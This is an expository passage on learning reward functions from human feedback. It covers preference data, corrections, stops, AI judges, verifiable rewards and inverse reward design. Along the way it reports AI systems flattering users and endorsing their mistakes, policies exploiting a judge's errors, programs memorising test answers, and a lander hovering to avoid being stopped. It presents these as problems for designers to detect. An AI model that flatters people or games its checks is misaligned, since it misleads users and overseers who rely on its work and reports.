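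The main result is more reassuring. The 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and charity. The ordinary assistant favoured arguments for whatever the person was already inclined to do, but its advice still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It seems to have given them useful information along with the flattery. A model can therefore flatter people without making their decisions more extreme, though the flattery can still do harm, for example by talking someone out of an apology.

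To examine how much of this comes from preference data, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with the user in three large collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values.

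| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference, in points | Difference when the user's moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Both answers agreed with the user equally in most comparisons in the last two collections and in the largest group of the first. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Preferring agreement in those cases does no harm in itself, but a model may learn from them that agreement is good in general. The large figure for Chatbot Arena in the last column is more worrying, because people preferred the answer that endorsed their mistake.

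Preference data isn't the only cause of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training.

They recommend checking the comparisons in which the user is wrong and giving them more weight if necessary. Another remedy is to ask someone who isn't being flattered. In one test, Cheng and colleagues used online forum posts from people seeking advice, all of whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. AI models sided with the person in 51% of these cases. A designer can also ask the same person a month later whether the advice helped, though by then it is harder to tell which answer was responsible.

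### What did the person mean by "better"?

A sensible answer to a preference query can still mislead a learner that misinterprets it. The standard formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were.

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so it has the lower total reward. They expect most people to prefer the second clip anyway.

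Their alternative measures a clip by its regret, which is the reward that the driver's decisions threw away. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that the best possible driving could still earn from that point on. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the clip with lower regret is now the more likely choice. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5.

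| Clip | V(start) | Reward during the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

With summed reward and β = 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 99% of the time, but with regret it predicts they will almost always choose the second.

If people judge by regret but the learner is built to assume they judge by summed reward, it has to score heading for a wall as bad in itself, and worse than a scrape. This may be harmless while nothing changes, because avoiding the wall is still right. But the learned scores depend on what that particular car could do. With much better brakes, heading for the wall in the same way might be safe, and the learner would still penalise it.

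Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simple driving-like grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. They also proved that if people answer according to regret, unlimited answers are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on summed reward don't guarantee this when people make no errors, when runs from the same starting point can differ in length, or when each clip contains only one step.

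The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people can recognise good decisions. A beginner watching two chess openings may only be able to say who won more pieces. When luck matters, people could judge either the outcome or the decision. For example, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket got a good outcome from a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the wording of the question can influence which one people judge.

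A designer can therefore ask explicitly for one or the other, for example "Which driver made better decisions?" or "Which result would you rather have?" The designer can also show complete runs that begin in the same situation, but these take longer to watch. If chance plays no part, the two models then make identical predictions, so it doesn't matter which is right.

### When two aims conflict

Both models still give each clip a single score. Drago and colleagues consider a person who cares about both speed and safety and has to compare a fast, risky drive with a slow, safe one. The person may be unable to say which is better, which isn't the same as finding them equally good.

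If the software requires an answer and the person picks at random, the learner gives both drives the same score after many such answers. Suppose a third drive is as risky as the first but a minute shorter, which makes it worth 1 point more. At β = 1, the learner therefore predicts that the person will choose the third drive over the safe second drive 73% of the time. But someone who couldn't weigh speed against safety before still can't when the risky drive is a minute shorter, so the learner has treated random answers as evidence of a trade-off the person never made.

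The usual workaround is to let people say that they can't compare the clips, and then discard the pair, as Christiano and colleagues did. Drago and colleagues keep these answers because they show where the person's aims conflict. Their model gives each drive a separate score for each aim and allows four answers. For two aims, let x and y be the first drive's advantage in speed and in safety. The probabilities of the answers are proportional to

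- exp((x + y)/2) for the first drive
- exp(−(x + y)/2) for the second drive
- exp(α) for "about equal"
- exp(γ · |x − y|/√2 + β′) for "can't compare".

Here α and β′ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive they are to conflict. With α = 1, β′ = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts these answers:

| First drive compared with the second | First | Second | About equal | Can't compare |
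|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points better on both aims | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 points better on speed, 3 worse on safety | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| The same on both | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |

A forced choice would produce a 50–50 split in both the second and third rows, so the learner couldn't tell a hard dilemma from a trivial difference.

The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that training any model with the properties they want can sometimes end at a solution that isn't the best one. With two aims, unlimited answers reveal the separate scores, but not which score belongs to which aim or how large the conflicts are compared with the overall scores. With three or more aims, the answers can't reliably separate them. Even a perfect result only identifies which policies are reasonable compromises, so somebody still has to choose one.

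Asking about each aim separately is often simpler. People can say which drive was faster and which felt safer, and the designer can then ask how many extra minutes they would accept for a given reduction in risk. That last question is difficult, but the person knows what trade-off they are deciding.

### When people disagree

Conflicts between people are harder to notice than conflicts within one person, because each person may give a clear answer. Suppose a building's managers ask its residents to choose between two heating settings. Setting A is worth 1 point to each of 60% of the residents, and setting B is worth 10 points to each of the other 40%. Neither group gains anything from the other group's setting.

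Preference comparisons record which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 point from setting A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 points from B and nothing from A. If everyone chooses the setting that benefits them, A wins by 60% to 40%, and a reward model trained on the pooled answers gives A the higher score. But the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points with A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 points with B.

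Noise can correct this, because people make fewer errors when their preference is stronger. At β = 1, residents who gain 1 point from A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 points from B almost never make a mistake. A then gets 44% of the answers, and B correctly wins. At β = 3, the first group answers more reliably and A gets 57%, so more careful answers make the pooled result wrong again. Designers can't rely on errors to measure the strength of preferences, since people may also answer carelessly for reasons unrelated to how much they care.

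Asking how much each option matters to people is a better fix. Residents could say how much they would pay for their preferred setting, though rich residents would then count for more. Any average also assumes that a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's, and no set of comparisons can establish that. If the system can treat people differently, it should avoid the problem by learning a separate reward function for each person or group. The managers can't do this if the building has only one thermostat.

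The choice of raters matters for the same reason. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement with wrong moral claims, while Community Alignment's participants slightly preferred the opposite. The two projects also used different questions and instructions, so the difference may not come only from the raters. But a company that trained on only one of these datasets would get a different model depending on which it chose, and it couldn't detect this from the data it had.

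### When both options are unacceptable

Even a single well-informed person with one clear aim can't use a comparison to reject both options. Suppose a language model drafts two pieces of medical advice, and both recommend a dangerous dose. 95% of the time, the person picks the draft that at least mentions side effects, so the learner infers a difference of 2.9 points. It would infer the same difference if both drafts were excellent and the person picked the better-written one equally often.

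Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, so the learner can find the best draft but can't tell whether it is good enough to send.

One fix is to add a reference option such as "give no advice" and set its score to zero. If people prefer no advice to a draft 88% of the time, that draft scores about −2 points and the system should give no advice. Asking people separately whether each draft is acceptable also works, and takes less effort than another comparison. Adding a "can't compare" option is not a substitute, because people can find two excellent answers hard to compare.

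A limit that the system must never break shouldn't be part of the reward. If a quick answer earns 10 points and a dangerous dose loses 1,000, a policy that maximises average reward will give the quick answer whenever doing so carries less than a 1% chance of a dangerous dose. The designer should have the software reject any dose above the limit, whatever its score.

### Do demonstrations have the same faults?

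Many of the problems with preference queries also affect demonstrations. A demonstrator who can't see a hidden error will act as if it weren't there. People's own behaviour can differ from what benefits them, as with the students who drove more aggressively than they wanted to be driven. Demonstrators with conflicting aims have to pick one route, and different demonstrators may pick different ones. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how people choose, so it can produce wrong inferences from demonstrations, just as reward modelling can from answers to queries. Like preference queries, demonstrations don't fix the zero point of the reward scale.

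A demonstration can convey more than the answer to a preference query, which gives at most one bit, and it doesn't need a policy that can already produce something worth showing. If both of a policy's answers to a medical question are bad, a demonstrator can look up the right dose or write that the patient should see a doctor.

Disagreement also harms a clone less. If 60% of the residents demonstrate setting A, which scores 0.6 points, and 40% demonstrate B, which scores 4, a clone that copies these proportions will average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 4, or about 2 points. That is worse than always choosing B, but better than following the majority and always choosing A.

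The most important difference is whether a method searches for new ways to win approval after people have given their data. Behavioural cloning copies a demonstrator's mistakes, including any flattery, but it doesn't search. Reinforcement learning on people's preferences does, so it can find errors that no human would have made and no rater will notice. Inverse reinforcement learning loses part of behavioural cloning's protection because it also ends with a search for high scores.

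A designer who already has a clone can use it to check for this problem. Ordinary raters judge a sample of the policy's answers before and after training on preferences, and experts with plenty of time check the same answers. If the raters' approval rises but the experts find no more correct answers than before, the training has mostly taught the policy to make its answers look good.

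## What can be used when none of the three will do?

When demonstrations, observations and preference queries all fail, people can often still provide another kind of data, and the right kind depends on what they can do reliably. For example, someone who can't steer a robot arm through a whole task may be able to push it back on course. A person may also be able to write a test for two programs without being able to tell which one is better.

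### When people can correct mistakes

Corrections cover the situations the policy gets into, which demonstrations often miss. DAgger, the remedy for compounding errors described earlier, relies on this. Ross and colleagues used it to teach a policy to steer a kart in a racing game. A person drove the first lap. In each later round, the policy drove a lap, and the person gave the joystick position they would have used for each of about 1,000 game images.

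After five rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. A policy cloned from the person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because they all looked much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. Cloning had the same problem in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A clone that ended up right against one often stayed stuck there, whereas DAgger collected the expert's answers for that position.

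DAgger is awkward for people because they have to give the correct joystick position while the policy is driving. In a common variation, the person watches and takes control when the policy goes wrong, and the policy learns from these takeovers. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reduces the effort further by letting people steer a real robot with occasional inputs. In three tasks (inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball), each round of training raised the success rate and reduced the steering needed in the next round.

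### Learning from a crash that didn't happen

A careful supervisor takes over before the policy reaches a dangerous position, so the data contain no examples of what to do there. The policy may still reach that position when nobody is supervising it. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predictions to make up for the missing examples.

Once a second, the software predicts a simulated car's path over the next ten steps if the car keeps repeating its current action. It draws the path on the screen, and the person takes over if the path leads to a crash. The policy learns to copy the person's action, as in ordinary cloning. The software also assumes that this action would be better than the policy's own at the next few points on the predicted path, and trains the policy to prefer it there.

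Suppose the car is heading for a parked lorry and the person steers gently left while there is still room. The software adds the preference "gently left rather than straight on" for four points the car never reached, each closer to the lorry. A gentle turn would not be enough very close to the lorry, so preferences for points far ahead of the car can be wrong. In the driving tests, the method worked best with four points, and using many more made it worse.

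| Training method | Steps controlled by the person | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Best earlier takeover method | 4,900 of 10,000 | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% |
| None (the person drives) | – | 95% |

The 10,000 steps took 12 minutes. Further tests, with a trained policy in place of the person, showed that the method needs both of its parts. It succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% when it only copied the corrections and 4% when it only used the preferences. However, all the tests were in simulation, and the method assumes that every correction is right.

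### Which parts of a correction matter?

A person who guides a charger into a phone has to get the sideways position right to the millimetre but can approach from various heights. If the learner copies every part of the correction equally closely, it will treat an arbitrary height as a requirement. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, avoid this by learning how much people's corrections vary in each part of an action. Reinforcement learning then looks for actions that succeed, while keeping this measure of distance from the person's corrections below a limit:

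distance = average of (policy's action − predicted correction)² / variance of the corrections, taken over all parts of the action

Suppose corrections have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre sideways and 10 millimetres in height. A sideways difference of 3 millimetres between the policy and the predicted correction adds 9 to the distance before averaging, while the same difference in height adds 0.09. The policy therefore has to stay close to the person's sideways corrections but is free to find a better height.

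This method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across three tasks on real robots and one in simulation. The policy it started from succeeded 38.8% of the time, and a method that didn't distinguish between the parts of a correction reached 57.5%. The largest gain was in hanging a snack packet by its hole, where success rose from 0% to 85%. All the methods received the same amount of practice, so part of the new method's advantage is that it learns faster. With about three times as much practice, the comparison method reached 97% at plugging in the phone charger, close to the new method's 100%.

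Consistent corrections can still be wrong, though. If an awkward joystick makes every correction too high by the same amount, the variance is small and the method will follow the mistake closely.

### When the supervisor does nothing

If a person is watching and could take over but doesn't, the robot's behaviour is probably acceptable. Bıyık describes a method called MILE that uses this evidence. It assumes that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

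P(takeover) = Φ(gain from the person's own action − cost of taking over)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose the effort of taking over subtracts 1 point from the benefit. If the person's action would be 2 points better than the robot's, the person takes over 84% of the time. If the two actions are equally good, the person takes over 16% of the time. If a learner starts by treating these two cases as equally likely, then after one moment without a takeover it should assign an 84% probability to the robot's action being as good as the person's.

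This works only if people notice mistakes and respond to them consistently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole. Participants thought the robot was learning, but it was following a script.

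| Robot's success rate without help | Necessary corrections that people missed | Successful attempts that people corrected anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 2% |
| 75% | 3% | 10% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot more. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. A missed correction does more harm than an unnecessary one, because the learner may treat a failure as a success, whereas an unnecessary correction still shows the right hole. A designer can estimate how often a supervisor misses mistakes by including a few deliberate, harmless mistakes, and give the absence of a correction less weight if that happens often.

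### What a stop doesn't reveal

An emergency stop takes less skill than a takeover, since the person only has to press a button. However, it shows what the robot shouldn't do, but not what it should do instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats stops as a supplement to other feedback because they aren't enough to train a reward model on their own.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that a policy trained only to avoid being stopped can fail at its task. A simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The policy learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

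Their remedy is to penalise both stops and changes from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy lands safely in 30% of runs, descends too fast and is stopped in 50%, and hovers in 20%. If chance plays no part, the smallest change that eliminates stops keeps landing and hovering in the same 3:2 ratio, so the new policy lands in 60% of runs and hovers in 40%. The starting policy provides the information about landing that the stops lack.

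In simulations with several bodies and kinds of supervisor, this method consistently did better than avoiding stops alone, even when the stops came late. It can't help if the starting policy contains no additional information. The researchers confirmed this with a starting policy they had trained only to avoid stops. That policy succeeded in almost half of its runs, and their method barely changed that. They didn't test the method with people.

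Stops are more useful when the system already has a reward function and needs them only to shorten its search. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) ends a run as soon as it enters situations that an expert would avoid, so the learner doesn't spend time exploring them. The learner then needs much less practice, but its policy is slightly worse. A person can press a stop button, or software can learn when to stop from a record of the situations an expert visits.

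Jeon and colleagues suggest that the person's choice of one kind of feedback over another is also evidence. If the person switched the arm off when they could have nudged it or told it what to do, that implies stopping was better than any correction they could easily have made.

### When people can grade a result

Grading two options separately can show that both are unacceptable, which comparing them can't. The simplest grade is a success label, which records whether an attempt worked.

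In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used success labels to improve robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. After learning from demonstrations, the robots practised each task, and people marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

One label for a whole attempt doesn't show which actions helped, so a second model learned to predict how many more steps the robot would need to finish. Suppose it predicts 60 steps and, five steps later, 50. The robot has spent 5 steps getting 10 steps closer, so its action scores +5. If the robot instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 80, the action scores −25. The policy trains on all the actions, each marked good or bad according to its score, and the software then prompts it for good ones.

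People also took over during some attempts, and the software marked everything they did as good. Amin and colleagues explain that takeovers weren't enough by themselves because interrupting a robot is disruptive, even experts' corrections vary in quality, and a person can't easily use corrections to make a robot slightly faster. The predicted number of steps rewards speed directly. On the espresso task and the more varied laundry task, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

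A success label covers only what the grader checks. In one of the laundry tests, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up. If the graders had ignored the collar, the labels would not have trained the policy to leave it facing up. Success labels are also useless if every attempt fails, and the designer then needs an easier version of the task or labels for separate steps.

Ratings on a longer scale can show partial progress. But one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and a person may become stricter as the robot improves.

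A slider that shows how much better one option is than another avoids some of this, because the person still compares two things. In the system of Wilde and colleagues, the slider runs from −1 (strongly prefer the second) to 1 (strongly prefer the first). Without noise, its position is

slider = difference in reward / (α · largest possible difference), limited to the range from −1 to 1

where α describes how readily someone uses the ends of the scale. Suppose two paths differ by 4 points and the largest possible difference is 10. A person with α = 1 moves the slider to 0.4, and a person with α = 0.5 moves it to 0.8. The learner therefore has to estimate α together with the reward weights. In return, a slider with 21 positions can reveal up to 4.4 bits per answer, compared with 1.6 for a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal".

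Wilde and colleagues tested the slider in two studies, with 18 and 14 people who taught a robot how they wanted it to serve a drink. After ten answers, the reward functions learned from the slider predicted people's later answers significantly better than those learned from choices. But people found choices easier and didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher with the slider. For a simple task, the extra detail from a slider may not be worth the effort.

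### When people can describe what they want

Someone who has watched the robot arm carry a cup can say "keep farther from the laptop". Bıyık describes a method that learns to match such comments with differences between trajectories, so the learner can infer which reward weights a comment supports. Learning from comments was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons in elapsed time, because people watched only one trajectory instead of two. What people choose to mention is also informative, since someone who complains about the laptop but not the height of the cup probably cares more about the laptop.

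The main weakness of language is ambiguity. "Be more careful" could mean move slower, higher or farther away, and "farther from the laptop" gives no distance. The robot can reduce the ambiguity by showing its new path and asking for another comment.

A description of the task can also replace comments on each attempt. ReWiND, another method that Bıyık describes, trains a reward model to estimate from video how much of a described task the robot has completed. The training data combine a small number of demonstrations of other tasks with a large public collection of robot recordings. These show mostly successes, so ReWiND creates failures by playing part of a video backwards. If a robot approaches a cup in six frames, for example, the altered video might show frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, with progress labelled as rising to four sixths and then falling to two sixths. ReWiND also pairs videos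 with the wrong instructions and sets their progress to zero.

For a new task, the robot then needs only a description. It practises while the reward model scores its progress. In tests with a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice improved the starting policies fivefold. But a video played backwards shows only some kinds of failure. When the video is of an arm carrying coffee, the reversed version shows the cup returning to where it started but never a spill, so the model may give a high score to an arm that delivers an empty cup.

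### When an AI model does the judging

A designer can also have a model compare the robot's attempts. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to score how well each camera image matches a description such as "open the door". The method adds up the scores for each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. These judgments are easy to obtain but unreliable, because an image of a hand near a door handle matches the description almost as well as an image of a hand turning it.

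Their software therefore checks each judgment against the reward model learned so far. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the judgment. If they strongly disagree, it reverses the judgment, and if the case is unclear, it may ask a more reliable source, such as a person or a larger model. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method needed 50% to 80% fewer answers from the reliable source than asking it every time, with equally good results. The method misses cases where the small model and the reward model make the same mistake. Sending a random sample of the agreed cases to a person would show how common these mistakes are.

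For written answers, the designer can write the standard as a rubric and have a language model apply it. A rubric for medical questions might give 2 points for the right dose, 1 for naming the main side effects and 1 for explaining when to see a doctor. A doctor writes the rubric once, and the model can then score millions of answers. Separate scores for each criterion also make it easier to see why an answer did well.

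But the judge's mistakes become part of the reward, and reinforcement learning searches for them. Suppose the judge recognises an invented dose 90% of the time. If the policy generates 20 answers with invented doses, and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets full marks. Training then makes similar answers more common.

A judge can also pass on biases that it learned from people. A judge built from a model that flatters people, like those that Cheng and colleagues tested, is likely to reward another model for flattery. Using several judges helps only if their biases differ, and judges trained on similar data may have the same biases. A better check is for experts to grade a sample of the answers that the judge scored highest, because training a model on the judge's scores makes the judge's mistakes most common among those answers.

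### When people can write a test

Sometimes a computer can check a result without human judgment, for example by testing whether a program returns the right output or a calculation gives the known answer. Scores from such checks are called verifiable rewards. The person provides a problem and a test, the model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely.

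Computer-checked proofs are the clearest example. A mathematician states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a model writes a proof in the same language. The proof checker tests every step by fixed rules and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and 0 if it isn't. Nobody has to know how to prove the theorem, or even be able to follow the proof. Tone has no effect on the checker, which solves the problem raised earlier of a person preferring whichever proof sounds more confident.

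People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a statement about real numbers accidentally begins with "if x² is less than 0". No real number satisfies this condition, so any conclusion follows, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that doesn't answer the intended question. But a person has to check the statement only once, however many proofs the model tries.

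Tests for programs leave more room for error because they cover only some inputs. If a function is supposed to sort lists and the test uses three lists, a program that stores the three answers will pass without sorting anything. More tests help, as long as the model can't see or change them. A program that is wrong for 5% of inputs passes 10 random tests 60% of the time, but 100 random tests 0.6% of the time.

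Tests also give no information about qualities they don't measure. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, became harder to read. The lander that hovered to avoid being stopped, a 2026 example of the same problem, met the condition that the supervisor checked without doing the task. A designer should therefore keep some tests out of training and have people read a sample of the programs that pass.

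A model can't learn from a test it never passes, just as a robot that never gets its key into the lock learns little from comparisons of its attempts. In theorem proving, the usual solution is to start with easier theorems.

### When people can write only a rough reward

A designer who can't write a reliable test may still be able to write a reward function that works in the situations they have thought about. Inverse reward design treats this function as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as the goal itself. It assumes that the designer chose a function that produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

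P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment)

Suppose the designer of the coffee robot includes a penalty for passing close to the laptop. If the laptop matters, the penalty improves the robot's behaviour by 2 points, so at β = 1 the designer would include it 88% of the time. If the laptop doesn't matter, the penalty makes no difference, and the designer would include it 50% of the time. A learner that starts with a 50% probability that the laptop matters should now raise it to 64%.

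The designer didn't mention aquariums in the reward function because the kitchen didn't have one. Any penalty for carrying coffee over an aquarium would have produced the same behaviour in that kitchen, so nothing can be inferred from the lack of a penalty. A robot that took the reward function literally would conclude that aquariums don't matter. With inverse reward design, a robot that enters a kitchen with an aquarium remains uncertain about whether it matters.

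Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose a route over the aquarium saves time worth 1 point, and the robot considers it equally likely that passing over an aquarium is worth −10, 0 or 10 points. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward will take the shortcut to save time. The designer has to make it plan for bad cases as well. In the worst case, the shortcut loses 9 points compared with going around, so a robot that plans for that case goes around.

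The main drawback is that the robot is too cautious and also avoids a new tablecloth or a bowl of fruit. It can ask about each unfamiliar object, which takes much less effort than specifying everything in advance. The method also can't protect anything that the robot's sensors and features don't distinguish, so if an aquarium looks like a table to the robot, the robot will carry coffee over the aquarium.

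### When nothing reliable exists

For some tasks, people can't provide any of the three. Suppose a family wants a system to decide whether an elderly parent should move into a care home. Nobody can demonstrate the right decision, its effects will take years to appear, and the relatives disagree about what matters. A reward model would still produce a score, but nobody could tell whether it was right.

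One option is to narrow the task to parts people can check. The system could list each home's costs, waiting time and medical services, and the family could compare these with the homes' own documents. It could also point out questions the family hasn't discussed, but it would not recommend a home.

The other option is to have the system propose an action and let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proves that a system unsure of what a person wants never does worse by letting that person stop it, as long as the person decides rationally. Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that applying to a certain home would benefit the family by 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 10. Applying without asking is worth 2 points on average. If the family always knows which case is true, asking first is worth 6, because they stop every harmful application.

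If the family is wrong 20% of the time in both cases, asking is still worth 4 points. If they are wrong 40% of the time, asking is worth 2, the same as not asking. But the value of not asking depends entirely on the system's 60% estimate, and there is no reason to trust that estimate without reliable data. If the family can't judge either, the system shouldn't submit the application, and the designer should look for a smaller step that the family can reverse, such as arranging a trial stay.

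## When should sources be combined, and in what order?

Designers often have several flawed sources instead of one good one. Someone who steers a robot arm clumsily may still answer preference queries about it well. A learner can use both the demonstrations and the answers, but if it gives the demonstrations too much weight, it will do worse than with the answers alone.

### One demonstration, then questions

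Methods that combine demonstrations with preference queries usually start with the demonstrations. A well-known example is DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* and Bıyık and colleagues later extended. It has four steps:

1. The person demonstrates the task, often only once.
2. The learner gives every possible set of reward weights a starting probability proportional to exp(β · R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the demonstration's score under those weights.
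3. The software shows two trajectories, the person picks the better one, and the learner updates the probabilities.
4. The learner repeats the third step until no question is worth the person's effort, or until it has asked a fixed number.

In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β at 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for answers. So if a demonstration scores 50 points more under one set of weights than under another, the first set starts out only 2.7 times as probable as the second. The formula is also a simplification, because it ignores how well other trajectories would have scored under the same weights.

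Palan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, using software to provide the demonstrations and answer the questions. With one demonstration and 10 questions, the learner estimated the weights as well as it did with no demonstration and 30 questions for driving, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm.

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for the lunar lander, but for driving, three were better only during the first 10 questions. For the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. The researchers explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that each poor one moved the starting probabilities further from the true weights.

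Fifteen people then used a keyboard to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person tried two systems. One learned from five demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, and the other learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both systems learned about equally well from a simulated user.

People significantly preferred the combined system, both for how well the robot did the task and for future use. Many had struggled to give demonstrations with the keyboard, and the demonstration-only system's arm often didn't move toward the goal. The study didn't test a system that used only questions, so it doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

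Participants didn't rate the combined system as significantly easier to use. The software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent around 11 minutes waiting. One person also found it hard to tell what the questions were about, possibly because the software chose them by volume removal.

In a variant of their method, Palan and colleagues also use the demonstration as a third option in the first question. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the winner becomes the third option in the next question, so every question includes at least one sensible trajectory. In simulation, this sped up learning most when the original demonstration was poor. Ranking three trajectories was also as informative as picking the best of five. This makes sense because a ranking of three has six possible outcomes, while a choice among five has five.

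### Should demonstrations always come first?

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that starting with demonstrations gives at least as much information as starting with questions. The robot has no influence on the demonstrations, so they are equally informative by themselves whenever the person gives them. But if the robot already has the demonstrations, it can use them to choose better questions.

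The proof works for a single question because the learner picks the most informative question it can find after the demonstration, so that question must be at least as good as the one it would have picked before the demonstration. The conclusion doesn't follow for several questions, because the learner picks each one for its immediate gain, and a good first question can leave it with a worse second one.

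The four combinations of route and height are a counterexample. Suppose each is equally likely to be right at first, the demonstrator produces the right combination half the time and each wrong one a sixth of the time, and the person answers two questions without error. A learner that starts with the questions can ask "wide or direct?" and "high or low?". The answers always identify the right combination, so the learner gains the full 2 bits.

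If the learner instead starts with a demonstration that is wide and high, it gives that combination a probability of 50% and each of the others 17%. Asking "is it wide and high?" would now add 1 bit, while "wide or direct?" would add 0.92, so the learner asks the first question. If the answer is no, three combinations remain, and the learner can't always tell them apart with one more question. On average, this learner ends up with 1.67 bits.

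This happens because the learner chooses its questions one at a time. A learner that planned both questions together could never do worse for having the demonstration first, because it could ignore the demonstration and ask the same two questions as before. But planning a whole series of questions is usually too slow.

The order seems to matter little when the demonstration is good. Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks with one demonstration and 15 questions, and using the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. The demonstration was the best trajectory in a large collection by the simulated user's own standards, so the test did not cover poor demonstrators.

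The order can matter more when the learner misjudges the demonstrator. An early demonstration affects which questions the learner asks, and whether it asks any. If the questions and answers were the same either way, the order would make no difference, because the learner would multiply the same probabilities.

The awkward joystick described earlier makes every demonstration wide and high, although the person wants the cup carried wide and low. After two demonstrations, a learner that assumes 70% reliability gives "wide and high" a probability of 94%. A question about the height then has an expected information gain of only 0.09 bits. If the designer has set the minimum at 0.2 bits, no question meets it, and the learner ends up with the wrong reward function. Starting with questions would have led to two about the route and two about the height. After four correct answers and the same two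 demonstrations, the learner would give "wide and low" a probability of 62%.

A designer can keep the demonstrations first and still catch this mistake by having the learner ask a few questions whose answers it can already predict. The designer has to add these questions because a learner that selects questions by information gain would never choose them. In the joystick example, one unexpected answer of "low" reduces the probability of "high" from 96% to 74%. Another question about the height then has an information gain of 0.43 bits, so the learner keeps asking, and after three such answers it gives "low" a probability of 97%. It also starts asking about the route, because a demonstrator who got the height wrong may have got the route wrong too.

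### Trusting only part of a demonstration

A demonstration can be reliable about one feature and useless about another, as with the person who kept the cup upright but ignored the laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep the reliable part and use preference queries for the rest. Their software sorts the features into three groups, using the same detection of neglected features as their earlier work, and treats each group differently:

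- For features the person attended to, the learner keeps the weights it inferred from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discards the inferred weights and starts again with no opinion.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes weights close to zero.

The learner then chooses questions by information gain. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so it asks about those without a special rule. The robot can also tell the person what it is uncertain about, for example by asking them to focus on the distance to the laptop. The learner then assumes that only this distance affected the answer.

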